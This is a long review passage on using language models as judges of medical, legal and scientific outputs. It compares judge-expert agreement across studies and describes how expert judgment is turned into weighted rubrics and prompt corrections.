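Five judges received the full rubric and four examples of human scores. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma (Google's medical model) on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 scored too harshly on eight criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro too leniently on eight.

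The equivalence test compares average scores, so a judge could pass it and still disagree with the clinicians about individual answers. The researchers measured agreement on individual answers with a version of kappa that gives more weight to large gaps. It averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models, so the models agreed with one another far more than with the clinicians.

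The judges shared some errors. Clinicians differed over whether some answers showed demographic bias, for example by age or gender, but almost every judge gave every answer a perfect score on that criterion. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content. The prompt instructed the judges to ignore length, but a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's length was associated with 2.6 times the odds of a higher score from Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.4 times the odds from Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.2 times the odds from clinicians.

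The clinicians favored answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favored answers from its own model family. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the clinicians, and Williams and colleagues point out that a judge could disagree with the panel because the judge is closer to the truth. Their study cannot settle this because it has no standard of correctness apart from the clinicians.

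The gap between the models' scores and the clinicians' was also wider when the material was in Kinyarwanda instead of English, by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 12 cents per answer in either language, compared with $9.17 for the clinicians.

The least encouraging results come from a German university hospital. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models as judges, ranging from Mistral's Magistral Small to Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. They chose open-weight models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies' servers. On four datasets labeled by specialists in the relevant field, the judges scored summaries of clinical reports and nursing records, compared pairs of discharge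 summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients.

When the team replaced the expert panel with a judge, 57.2% of the ratings on the scored summaries moved to a different category, and a different summary won in 41.7% of the discharge summary comparisons. A hospital using such comparisons to choose between two systems could easily buy the wrong one.

Pairwise judging was the weakest form for every model. Over all criteria, the judges scored between 0.20 and 0.50 on Gwet's coefficient, a relative of kappa that is more reliable when one label is much more common than the others. Agreement among the experts was above 0.6, which is usually considered substantial. The judges' inconsistency limits how closely they can match any panel. Reversing the order of the two summaries changed 17% of verdicts for the most stable judge, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, and 34% for MedGemma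 27B.

When judges scored single documents, how closely they matched the experts depended heavily on the dataset. On report summaries, every judge's average error was larger than the experts' 0.53 points. On nursing summaries, most judges were statistically indistinguishable from the experts, but the experts were easier to match there because they disagreed more with each other, with an average error of 0.82 points.

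Reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had larger errors than the ordinary version on the report summaries, but it did better on yes-or-no questions about stigmatizing language in nursing records. This audit did not test stronger commercial models, which might do better on all these tasks.

### Law

The evidence from law is thinner, and two studies of exam papers suggest opposite conclusions. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,841 open questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The judge compares a candidate's essay with a reference answer for each question.

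The judge was not trained on expert labels, but two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, drafted its grading prompt and revised it by trial and error with GPT-4o as the judge. They found it hard to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes. Under the final prompt, the judge checks whether an essay follows the structure of the model answer and deducts points for invented or incorrect citations of statutes.

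The benchmark gives each essay the lowest of three models' scores. If GPT-4o gives an essay 70, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gives it 60 and DeepSeek-V3 gives it 65, the essay gets 60. Taking the minimum counteracts leniency, including any tendency of a model to favor its own essays. An average would be less effective, because one lenient judge would still raise the score.

In a test, three legal experts graded 50 answers. An ensemble of models matched each pair of experts more closely than the third expert did, which is the condition for replacing a member of the panel. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also outperformed the human judges individually.

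*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Bad* (2025) tested several language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee graded their papers, and none of the models passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. GPT-4o, used as a judge model, scored every paper higher than the committee did.

The penalties in the Zurich prompt are a likely reason for the contrast between the two studies, since lawyers had adjusted them until they were satisfied with the grades. Similarly, Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge for medical education that graded too generously until its instructions explicitly called for stricter marking. The age of the model cannot explain the contrast, because GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. Neither can Fan and colleagues' minimum rule, because GPT-4o did well in Zurich without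 it.

The two tests also set different standards. In Zurich, the judge only had to be as close to the experts as they were to one another, so a slightly generous judge could still succeed if the experts differed widely. The Polish committee issued one official grade, so any higher grade counts against the judge. Leniency also matters more in an exam with a pass mark than in a ranking, because a judge that adds ten points to every paper still ranks the candidates correctly but passes some who should fail.

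The results from the Thai bar exam and *LexRubric* are mixed, and both studies used small sets of questions. The Zurich result also rests on just 50 answers. That is enough to show that a judge can be competitive with experts on essays of that kind, but not to rule out serious weaknesses in particular areas of law.

### Science and professional work

Scientists' overall preferences are hard for judges to predict. *SciArena* (2025) is a platform where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. The best judge there, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

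GDPval, which covers occupations including engineers, nurses and lawyers, reports a similar figure. Its automated grader agreed with experts' choices between two pieces of work about 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so the grader was within about five percentage points of their level.

PaperBench instead has its judge decide whether a replication of a machine-learning paper meets each of many small requirements in a rubric, such as whether the code implements a certain step. The o3-mini judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grades, which cannot be compared directly with the 65.1% figure because F1 and percent agreement are different scales. The tasks also differ, since a rubric requirement states what the judge should look for, while a scientist choosing the better of two answers may have reasons that appear nowhere in the prompt.

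### What predicts close agreement

The table lists the main medical comparisons and the early study of dietitians and psychologists. The studies use different measures, so figures should be compared only within each row.

| Study | Judge | What it graded | Experts | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | GPT-4, told to act as an expert | Better of two answers, 25 pairs per field | 10 per field | 68% and 64% | 75% and 72% |
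| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 424 question-specific criteria, met or not met | 2 | Kappa 0.53 | Kappa 0.52 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Short answers to 200 questions, correct or incorrect | 10 | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Jury of ten models | Whether facts appear in a summary | 7 | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Williams and colleagues | Average of five judges | About 3,000 answers, 11 general criteria scored 1 to 5 | 6 | Kappa 0.22 | Kappa 0.32 |
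| Pakull and colleagues | Six open-weight models | Better of two discharge summaries | 4 | Gwet 0.20 to 0.50 | Gwet above 0.6 |

The judges that matched physicians all answered a narrow question: whether a reply met a stated criterion, whether an answer meant the same as the one on the flashcard, or whether a fact was present. The judges that fell clearly short had to rate a general quality on a scale or choose the better text. GPT-5's results in two of the studies illustrate the difference. It agreed with oncology fellows as closely as they agreed with each other, but matched the Rwandan clinicians on only two of 11 criteria.

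Williams and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why their results differ from HealthBench's. HealthBench's judge checked whether a specific criterion had been met, while the Rwandan rubric used scores for broad qualities such as alignment with medical consensus. A reference answer probably helps for a similar reason, because it shows what the experts were looking for.

The pattern is suggestive but not proven, because the studies also differ in language, medical setting and models, and none of them changed only how specific the question was. Pakull and colleagues came closest to an experiment in the German hospital audit, where they added explicit rules to the judges' prompts. The rules made some models worse, particularly at judging whether a summary was thorough. Evidently, lengthening the instructions for a vague criterion does not have the same effect as using a criterion specific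 to the case.

Newer and larger models generally make better judges, but the gain varies, so a team has to measure it for itself. Philipp and colleagues gave all their judges the same task, which allows a direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.595, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, had 0.694. Gemma 3 rose from 0.327 in a small version to 0.558 in a much larger one. But GPT-5.4 Nano, at 0.560, barely improved on GPT-5 Nano's 0.541. Most of the judges in this literature date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well exceed the figures above.

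It also helps if the judge did not write the answers it is grading. In the German flashcard study, four of the five judges that graded their own answers rated them more favorably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A judge can therefore match experts well overall and still distort a comparison between its own developer's model and a competitor's.

The benefit of pooling several judges has varied widely. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the jury of ten agreed with the physicians much better than any of its members did. In the flashcard study, the best combination of five models had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose the combination using the same cards they tested it on.

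The Rwandan study shows why pooling judges can fail. A jury that gave all five models equal weight was equivalent to the clinicians on only one criterion, fewer than Claude Opus 4.1 alone. When the weights were chosen to fit the clinicians' scores, the best jury was equivalent on five criteria. Combining judges cancels errors that differ between models, such as GPT-5's harshness and Gemini's leniency. It cannot cancel an error that all the models make, such as missing demographic bias, so no weighting could have produced a jury that noticed it. A later South African study used expert labels to build a better jury.

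A small sample makes an estimate of agreement less certain but does not bias it. The physicians' kappa of 0.67 in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.83, and Gemini 3 Flash's 0.694 on 200 flashcards has one from 0.62 to 0.75. A difference of a few hundredths between a judge and an expert is therefore no reason to prefer either.

**Agreement among the experts.** Judges tend to agree with experts more where the experts agree among themselves. On the German hospital's discharge summaries, the judges were much more accurate on pairs where the experts had a clearer majority than on the pairs that divided them most. This is partly because no judge can match two opposite labels for the same pair.

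Judges can still differ from experts who agree closely with one another. The German experts agreed most on which of two discharge summaries seemed to have been written by a person. Their Gwet coefficient was 0.93, while the judges' ranged from 0.12 to 0.81 depending on the model and prompt. The clinicians recognized something in the summaries that general-purpose models did not reliably detect. Williams and colleagues think the gap in Rwanda came mainly from a lack of clinical knowledge about the local setting. They expect that a prompt with Rwandan treatment guidelines, information on local diseases and worked examples might narrow the gap, but they have not yet tried it.

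## How is expert judgment turned into a rubric that a model can apply?

Judge models match experts most closely when they answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply mentions a particular warning. But experts often start with a broader verdict, for example that a note is unsafe or that one answer is better than another. Rubric distillation breaks such verdicts into explicit criteria so that a judge model can apply the experts' standard to new cases.

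Experts usually start by grading outputs or commenting on them. A person or a language model then extracts criteria from the grades and comments. The team merges overlapping criteria, gives each one a weight, and tests whether the rubric reproduces the experts' verdicts.

### From a preference to a list of criteria

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed most of this process with 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest. The physicians agreed only 60% to 64% of the time with the ordinary users who had first compared the answers, so labels from the public would have set a different standard.

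GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. The prompt required each criterion to make sense by itself and to be checkable from the text of an answer. The physicians' choice did not come with a reason, so the model had to infer one, and a plausible reason could be wrong.

Physicians then corrected the guesses. One physician marked incorrect criteria, clarified vague ones and noted missing ones, and a second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, 15% in the second and 9% in the third.

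A rubric for one question is of little use for the next, so Lyu and colleagues merged the criteria into general principles. They first sorted the criteria by how urgent the problem was, how much information was missing, whether the user was a health professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wanted done. Within each group, they clustered criteria with similar meanings and summarized each cluster as a principle. Physicians then revised each principle until they agreed on it. This produced 119 principles. One covers questions that nobody could settle without an examination or a test, and requires an answer to state this limit, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a concrete, low-risk next step.

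For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the situation, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric for that question, without needing a physician. Lyu and colleagues tested the rubrics as training rewards for other models and as guidance for models revising their own answers. They did not measure whether a judge using these rubrics would choose the answers physicians prefer.

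### Calculating a score

The scoring formula in the first section only adds points. Many medical rubrics also subtract them for harmful content:

score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / (total points available)

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with weights from −10 to +10, reserving the extremes for details that a patient's life could depend on. Only positive weights count toward the total points available, and a result below zero counts as zero.

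Suppose an otherwise healthy adult has had vomiting and diarrhea for a day, several relatives have the same symptoms, and the adult asks a chatbot what to do. The rubric below has five criteria. The first and last follow examples in *LiveMedBench*, while the others and the weights are illustrative.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies norovirus as the likely cause | +10 | Met | Met | Not met |
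| Advises frequent small drinks to prevent dehydration | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that require urgent care | +6 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to avoid infecting others | +2 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recommends antibiotics | −10 | Not met | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **76** | **60** | **0** |

The positive weights add up to 25. Answer A earns 10 + 7 + 2 = 19 points with no penalty, so it scores 19/25, or 76%. Answer B earns all 25 points but loses 10 for recommending antibiotics, which do not work against a virus, so it scores 15/25, or 60%. Answer C earns 7 points and loses 10, and its total of −3 becomes zero.

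Answer B still gets a respectable score because its good points offset a serious error. Enough points elsewhere can always offset a penalty in a sum, so a team that wants some errors to fail an answer outright has to check for them separately. The judge also has to mark the fifth criterion "met" when the answer contains the error. If it uses "met" only for good qualities, it will reverse the penalty, so Yan and colleagues explain the rule in the judge's prompt.

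Marking criteria one at a time is easy enough for a fairly small model to do much of it. Lyu and colleagues had four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 redo 11,446 verdicts that GPT-4.1 had made on HealthBench criteria. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave the same verdict 76.4% of the time. The 32-billion version matched 87.6% of the verdicts, and the 235-billion version matched 87.9%. Because the comparison was with GPT-4.1 rather than physicians, some of the larger models' disagreements may be cases where GPT-4.1 was wrong.

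### Criteria that experts write for each case

The most direct way to get a rubric is to have experts write one for every case. HealthBench is the largest example. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench's physicians produced more than 48,000 criteria for about 5,000 conversations over 11 months, or roughly ten per conversation. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty. Even with written criteria, the physicians gave opposite verdicts on more than a fifth of the cases that two of them graded.

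The argument for writing criteria case by case is that a good answer depends on the patient. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found almost no agreement among reviewers who applied a general nine-item instrument to emergency department notes. A criterion such as "records that the patient stopped the drug because of dizziness" leaves much less room for interpretation than "thorough", but it is useless for any other patient.

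In Shah and colleagues' study, each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes for the visit, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, starting from either an empty page or a draft. The typical rubric had five criteria, and every rubric had to include one for completeness and one for not repeating what was already in the patient's chart.

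The team then tested whether the rubric could reproduce the clinician's choice. A model scored the best note and the worst note three times each. The rubric passed only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. For example, if the best note scored 85, 88 and 90 and the worst scored 60, 72 and 86, the rubric would fail because 86 is higher than 85.

Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 (53%) passed. The study used 1,646 of these, two for each of its 823 cases. Under these rubrics, the best note typically scored 83 percentage points above the worst. The gap is that large partly because the study had already discarded rubrics that failed to separate the two notes.

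This best-worst check is one of the more useful ideas in this literature because it takes little effort and starts from a clinician's overall judgment. But it is a weak test of whether a rubric will work on other notes, because the clinician wrote the criteria after seeing both notes and could pass by listing whatever differed between them. A stricter version would have the clinician rank a few more notes before writing the criteria, and use those notes only for the test.

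### Drafts for experts to revise

Experts can revise a draft faster than they can write a rubric. In the *ClinAlign* project, 111 physicians spent 632 hours revising drafts, or about 5.4 minutes per rubric, and were paid $15,173, or $2.16 per rubric. Shah and colleagues' clinicians, who wrote the rubrics themselves, needed 17.7 minutes for each accepted rubric, at a cost of $29.50. Most of the cost difference comes from pay, which was $24 an hour in *ClinAlign* and $100 in Shah and colleagues' project, but the drafts also appear to have cut the time by about two thirds. The times are not strictly comparable, because Shah and colleagues' clinicians also had to read visit transcripts.

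The saving carries a risk that reviewers will miss gaps in the draft, because noticing a missing criterion takes more independent thought than spotting a wrong one. At five minutes per rubric, physicians may have accepted reasonable-looking drafts that they would never have written themselves. The high pass rate in the first round could reflect good drafts, quick reading, or both.

The only evidence that the physicians' revisions helped comes from using the rubrics as training rewards. A small Qwen3 model scored 51.0% on HealthBench when trained on the revised rubrics and 46.9% when trained on the unrevised drafts. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, it scored higher when trained on the drafts (85.3%) than on the revised rubrics (81.7%). The revisions probably improved the rubrics overall, but not in every respect.

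### Criteria that work across cases

Experts can avoid writing a rubric for every case if the same criteria recur. Yang and colleagues reduced the physician-written criteria from one HealthBench theme, tasks involving health data, to 29 general ones. They converted each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped criteria with similar embeddings. One group included a criterion about reporting a patient's details accurately and another about not inventing laboratory results. It became a general rule against making up clinical information that the user has not provided.

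People then adjusted the groups, moved misplaced criteria and removed outliers. Two domain experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, about a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95% of them, with a kappa of 0.9. This shows that the groups are coherent, but replacing a group with a single sentence can still lose something important.

Some of the 29 criteria make sense only for patients like the ones who prompted them. One requires that an answer "should provide a combination therapy", which is right for some infections and cancers but wrong for most complaints. The method therefore needs a second step, in which a model rates each criterion's relevance to the conversation from 1 to 5. Only the higher-rated criteria count, on average 11.5 of the 29.

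When Yang and colleagues put the criteria into GPT-4.1's prompt as guidance for writing answers, this selection step raised its score on the health data tasks from 0.328, with all 29 criteria, to 0.445. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, using HealthBench's original rubrics. In a separate check, the selected criteria matched those physicians had considered applicable 83% of the time. The remaining errors are hard to notice because the judge doesn't check for a hazard if the selector leaves out the relevant safety criterion. Like *ClinAlign*, *Health-SCORE* tested its criteria as training rewards and as guidance in prompts, so it does not show how well a judge using them would agree with physicians.

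*ClinConsensus* combines general and case-specific criteria. Each of its 2,500 Chinese cases has 30 criteria, a number the team chose after a pilot in which most cases needed 28 to 32. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and many of these name particular drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. The more widely shared criteria cover matters such as communication and safety. Complex cases have more specific criteria and fewer shared ones than simple cases. This seems sensible, because physicians spend their time on content that no general list could supply.

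### RubricsTree

RubricsTree (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges reusable criteria in a tree for evaluating a personal health agent, an AI system that gives advice based on a user's health records and wearable data. The main branches are broad abilities, such as medical skill and correct use of the patient's data. These divide into narrower topics and end in more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A physician-led panel of experts built the tree by going through 4,000 real user queries and adding criteria wherever the existing ones were not enough to judge whether an answer was good.

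To grade an answer, a model starts at the top of the tree and follows only the branches relevant to the query. For a question about sleep, it would skip the criteria for drug interactions unless the user's data made them relevant. The model includes criteria more readily for emergencies, because leaving out a necessary criterion is worse than adding an unnecessary one.

The shape of the tree determines the weights. The whole tree has a weight of 1, and each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If the tree has two main branches and one of them has four topics with five criteria each, each criterion in that branch weighs 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/40. If the other main branch has only two topics with five criteria each, its criteria weigh 1/20 each. This method avoids arguments about individual weights, but one criterion can count twice as much as another just because its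 branch has fewer topics. A warning about a dangerous drug combination and a reminder to be polite could easily have the same weight. Weights can also be estimated by regression on the scores that experts give.

Six experts who had not worked on the tree evaluated the system. The intraclass correlation between the system's scores and theirs was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for the baseline, an existing evaluator that scores answers on general principles. Cohen's kappa for individual criteria rose from 0.431 to 0.787. Kappa improved most for action plans and for questions about health data, and least for questions about symptoms, where it rose from 0.540 to 0.724.

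These are some of the highest agreement figures in medicine, but they measure agreement with a mixed panel of one physician and five specialists in health fields. The way the team measured agreement probably raised the figures too. Kappa compares verdicts on the same criterion, so the experts must have applied the criteria of whichever system they were checking, and narrow yes-or-no criteria are easier to agree on. High agreement on the criteria does not prove that the experts would have reached the same overall verdict without them.

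Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the panel. They replaced users' real health data with plausible but false values, had the agent answer, and checked whether the evaluator gave those answers lower scores. RubricsTree did so in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of query, while the baseline did so in 49% to 58%, which is about chance. When the team removed important instructions instead, RubricsTree's advantage was smaller, at 63% to 76% compared with 40% to 69% for the baseline. The false-data test favors RubricsTree, which has a whole branch on the use of a patient's data, but the baseline's failure to detect false data is still a serious weakness.

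With all four judge models tested, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were also more consistent from run to run than the baseline's.

### Can a model write the rubric alone?

Model-written rubrics cost so little that even slightly worse ones could be good value. Shah and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same case materials as the clinicians and had it write one rubric per case, with four to six weighted criteria. All 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, and each cost less than a thousandth as much as one written by a clinician.

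For each version of the AI scribe, the team used every rubric to rank the same ten notes per case and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. The table gives the median across cases.

| Version of the scribe | Median score of its notes | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
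| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, a clinician's rubric agreed better with another clinician's than with o3's. The difference was modest, about four of the 45 pairs of notes for version 1 if there were no ties. From version 5 onward, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's as well as a second clinician's did, or slightly better.

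Most of this convergence came from lower agreement between clinicians' rubrics. Version 5 introduced newer language models, and its notes were so good that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When nearly all the notes are good, small differences determine the ranking, so two clinicians' rubrics are less likely to rank the notes in the same order. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression.

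They also credit better rubrics from o3, because o3's agreement with the clinicians rose while the clinicians' agreement with one another fell. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same and only the notes changed. Perhaps o3's criteria happened to cover the weaknesses that remained in the better notes.

A team with a mature system could therefore use o3's rubrics to look for small declines in quality across many cases. Clinician-written rubrics had a clear advantage on the first four versions, when the system still made large and varied errors, so a team at that stage has more reason to use them. Even where the taus are equal, this does not show that o3's rubrics capture what matters clinically, because two rubrics can rank notes in the same order for different reasons. The o3 rubrics also did not go through the best-worst check. Adding it would only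 require a clinician to pick two notes, which is much quicker than writing criteria.

Models write better rubrics when they start from an expert's answer. Yan and colleagues collected real medical questions from online communities, along with replies from verified physicians, and had Qwen3-4B, a very small model, turn each reply into criteria. Two physicians reviewed 292 of the criteria and judged 96% and 91% to be accurate and relevant. They did not check for missing criteria, and a rubric whose criteria are all valid can still omit the most important one. Anything the original physician forgot to mention will also be missing from the rubric.

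### Itemized rubrics and single scores

The argument for rubrics is that a judge grades better with a list of criteria than when it gives one overall score. *LiveMedBench* tested this by having GPT-4.1 grade answers to 50 cases twice, once by marking each criterion and once with a single score for general quality. Yan and colleagues found that the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the average of two physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the single scores.

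The single scores were too generous, favored longer answers and often failed to reflect safety hazards, while some answers that overlooked a reason not to use a treatment scored zero under the rubric. On individual criteria, GPT-4.1 still agreed with the physicians noticeably less than they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.89.

The small sample weakens the comparison. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at about 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric and −0.02 to 0.50 for the single score. A more important problem is that the physicians graded the answers against the same criteria as the judge that used the rubric. Their scores therefore reflected only what the rubric covered, which gave that judge an advantage over the one that had never seen it.

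A fairer test would have physicians give an overall verdict before seeing any criteria, then check which method comes closer to that verdict. Shah and colleagues' clinicians chose the best and worst notes this way, but the study had no single-score judge for comparison. The claim is still likely to be right, since RubricsTree also beat its baseline on answers with false data, a test that didn't rely on expert scores. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and a newer model than GPT-4.1 might give better overall scores.

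A rubric score also needs a human reference point, because even an expert's answer may score far below full marks. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians graded them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria on average, about 10 of the 30, because physicians write what the patient needs to know and the rubric lists everything a good answer might contain. The team therefore gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. A model can exceed the physicians' 34% by being more thorough, or merely by writing more.

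### Criteria change as experts see more outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people's criteria change as they grade, which it calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. All of the methods above depend on experts knowing what they want before they grade, or at least keeping the same standard while they do it.

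The study had nine participants, all software practitioners who used language models in their work, so it did not test specialists. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposed criteria and the participant graded outputs as good or bad. The tool then wrote several automatic checks for each criterion, some in code and some as prompts for a judge model, and kept the ones that best matched the grades.

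Some participants added criteria when they came across a kind of error they had not anticipated, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how often such entities appeared, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

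Adding a criterion usually improves a rubric, but relaxing one is more worrying because the standard then adapts to what the system usually produces. A clinician who reads fifty notes that omit the patient's reasons for refusing a drug might stop counting the omission as a fault. Professional standards may make specialists less likely to shift their criteria than people grading tweets, but this needs checking.

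Drift also affects the labels. If an expert's standard changes halfway through labeling, a judge that follows the final rubric perfectly will appear to make errors on the early cases. The team can limit this by having experts read a varied sample before writing criteria, and one of Shankar's participants suggested at least 20 examples. When the criteria change later, the experts need to regrade the affected cases, particularly those in the held-out set. The team also needs to revisit the rubric when a new system makes new kinds of errors, because the people who wrote it saw only older systems' outputs.

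### What never reaches the rubric

Experts may never put part of their standard into words. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but they meant different things by it. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted no mention of the company, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The study's tool wrote the same check for both, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades. More grades would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check used the same interpretation of the criterion.

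Specialists have the same difficulty with richer material. Shah and colleagues' clinicians said that the hardest things to express as criteria were how a note should document treatment plans made during the visit, who had said what, and the patient's emotions. They still rated their rubrics 4 out of 5 for capturing what a note should contain. This rating is weak evidence that the rubrics were complete, because people cannot easily notice the parts of their judgment they have not put into words. If two outputs get the same rubric score but the expert clearly prefers one, that suggests a criterion is missing, and asking the expert to explain the preference may reveal it.

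People write down other criteria but later drop them because they are hard to check. When EvalGen found no automatic check that matched a participant's grades for a criterion, participants deleted that criterion without complaint. The remaining criteria agreed better with the participants' grades but covered less of what the participants had originally cared about.

The more formal methods can have the same effect. The best-worst check rejected 47% of the clinicians' rubrics. Some were surely bad, and others failed because the notes were too similar to separate. But a rubric can also fail because it depends on something the scoring model cannot judge reliably, such as whether a note conveys a patient's distress. *Health-SCORE* removes outliers when it clusters criteria, which favors common criteria over a rare one that might matter greatly to a single patient.

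If a team drops the criteria that its judge model cannot apply, the published score covers only the part of the experts' standard that was easy to automate, and its high agreement with experts comes partly from leaving out the difficult questions. To guard against this, teams can list every criterion they drop and the reason. People can also keep checking a sample of cases against any dropped criterion that experts consider important.

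## What can a few dozen to a few hundred labels do without retraining the judge?

A judge model with a good rubric can still grade more strictly or more leniently than experts do. Expert labels can correct some of this without changing the model's weights. This suits teams that can access a commercial model only through its API, and teams with too few labels for training. They can put the labels in the prompt, use them to rewrite the prompt, or use them to fit a correction to the judge's scores.

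### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to show the judge a few outputs with the experts' scores, which is known as few-shot prompting. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found it in 12 of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, with 1 to 12 examples. It takes minutes to set up, and the examples can clarify what a rubric leaves vague, such as how many points to deduct for an omission.

The evidence that adding scored examples to a judge's prompt helps is weak. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) added five scored examples to the prompt of a Qwen3-32B judge and tested it on five clinical reasoning tasks that physicians had already scored. Agreement with the physicians improved on some tasks and stayed the same or fell on others. For consultation notes, the share of the judge's scores that were close to the physicians' (within 10%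 of the scale) fell from 76% to 67%.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, put up to 80 labeled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt and saw only marginal gains. The labels came from chatbot users and general annotators rather than specialists, and the test used a single split of the data because long prompts are expensive. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a more favorable result from 2024, in which Krolik and colleagues improved a judge of medical answers by adding examples to its prompt. They also added general guidelines, so the examples may explain only part of the improvement.

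Five examples may help so unreliably because they cover only a few of the situations a judge must handle. The disappointing results also come from fairly weak models, and current models may benefit more from examples. A team can easily check whether examples help its judge by running it with and without them on held-out cases.

### Rewriting the prompt automatically

Labels can also help a team choose between prompts. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared four human-written prompts against expert ratings. One had the judge list errors, from which the score was calculated. Another asked for an overall score as well, and the other two supplied a scoring formula or a rubric. A prompt optimizer instead has a language model write new prompts based on the judge's mistakes.

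In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) used an optimizer called GEPA to build a judge of transcription errors in medical conversations. The judge compares what a patient said with what the speech recognition software wrote and rates the clinical impact of the difference as none, minimal or significant. Two ophthalmologists labeled 298 pairs, agreed on 79% of them (a kappa of 0.54) and settled the rest by discussion. The team used 218 pairs to improve the prompt, 30 to choose between versions and 50 for the final test.

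GEPA revises the judge's prompt in a loop. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels three training examples with the current prompt. For each wrong answer, the optimizer writes a comment on what went wrong and how serious it was. Gemini then reads the prompt, its wrong answers and the comments, and proposes revised prompts. The optimizer tries these on the validation examples and starts again from the promising ones. It keeps several prompts that do well on different examples, since a prompt with a mediocre average score may contain a useful instruction that the others lack.

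The optimizer can penalize some mistakes more than others. Ellis and colleagues awarded 1.2 to 1.5 points for a correct label and a small positive score for a neighboring one. They deducted 1.2 points for calling a significant error harmless and 1.0 for the opposite mistake. Clinicians can set such penalties without labeling any more cases.

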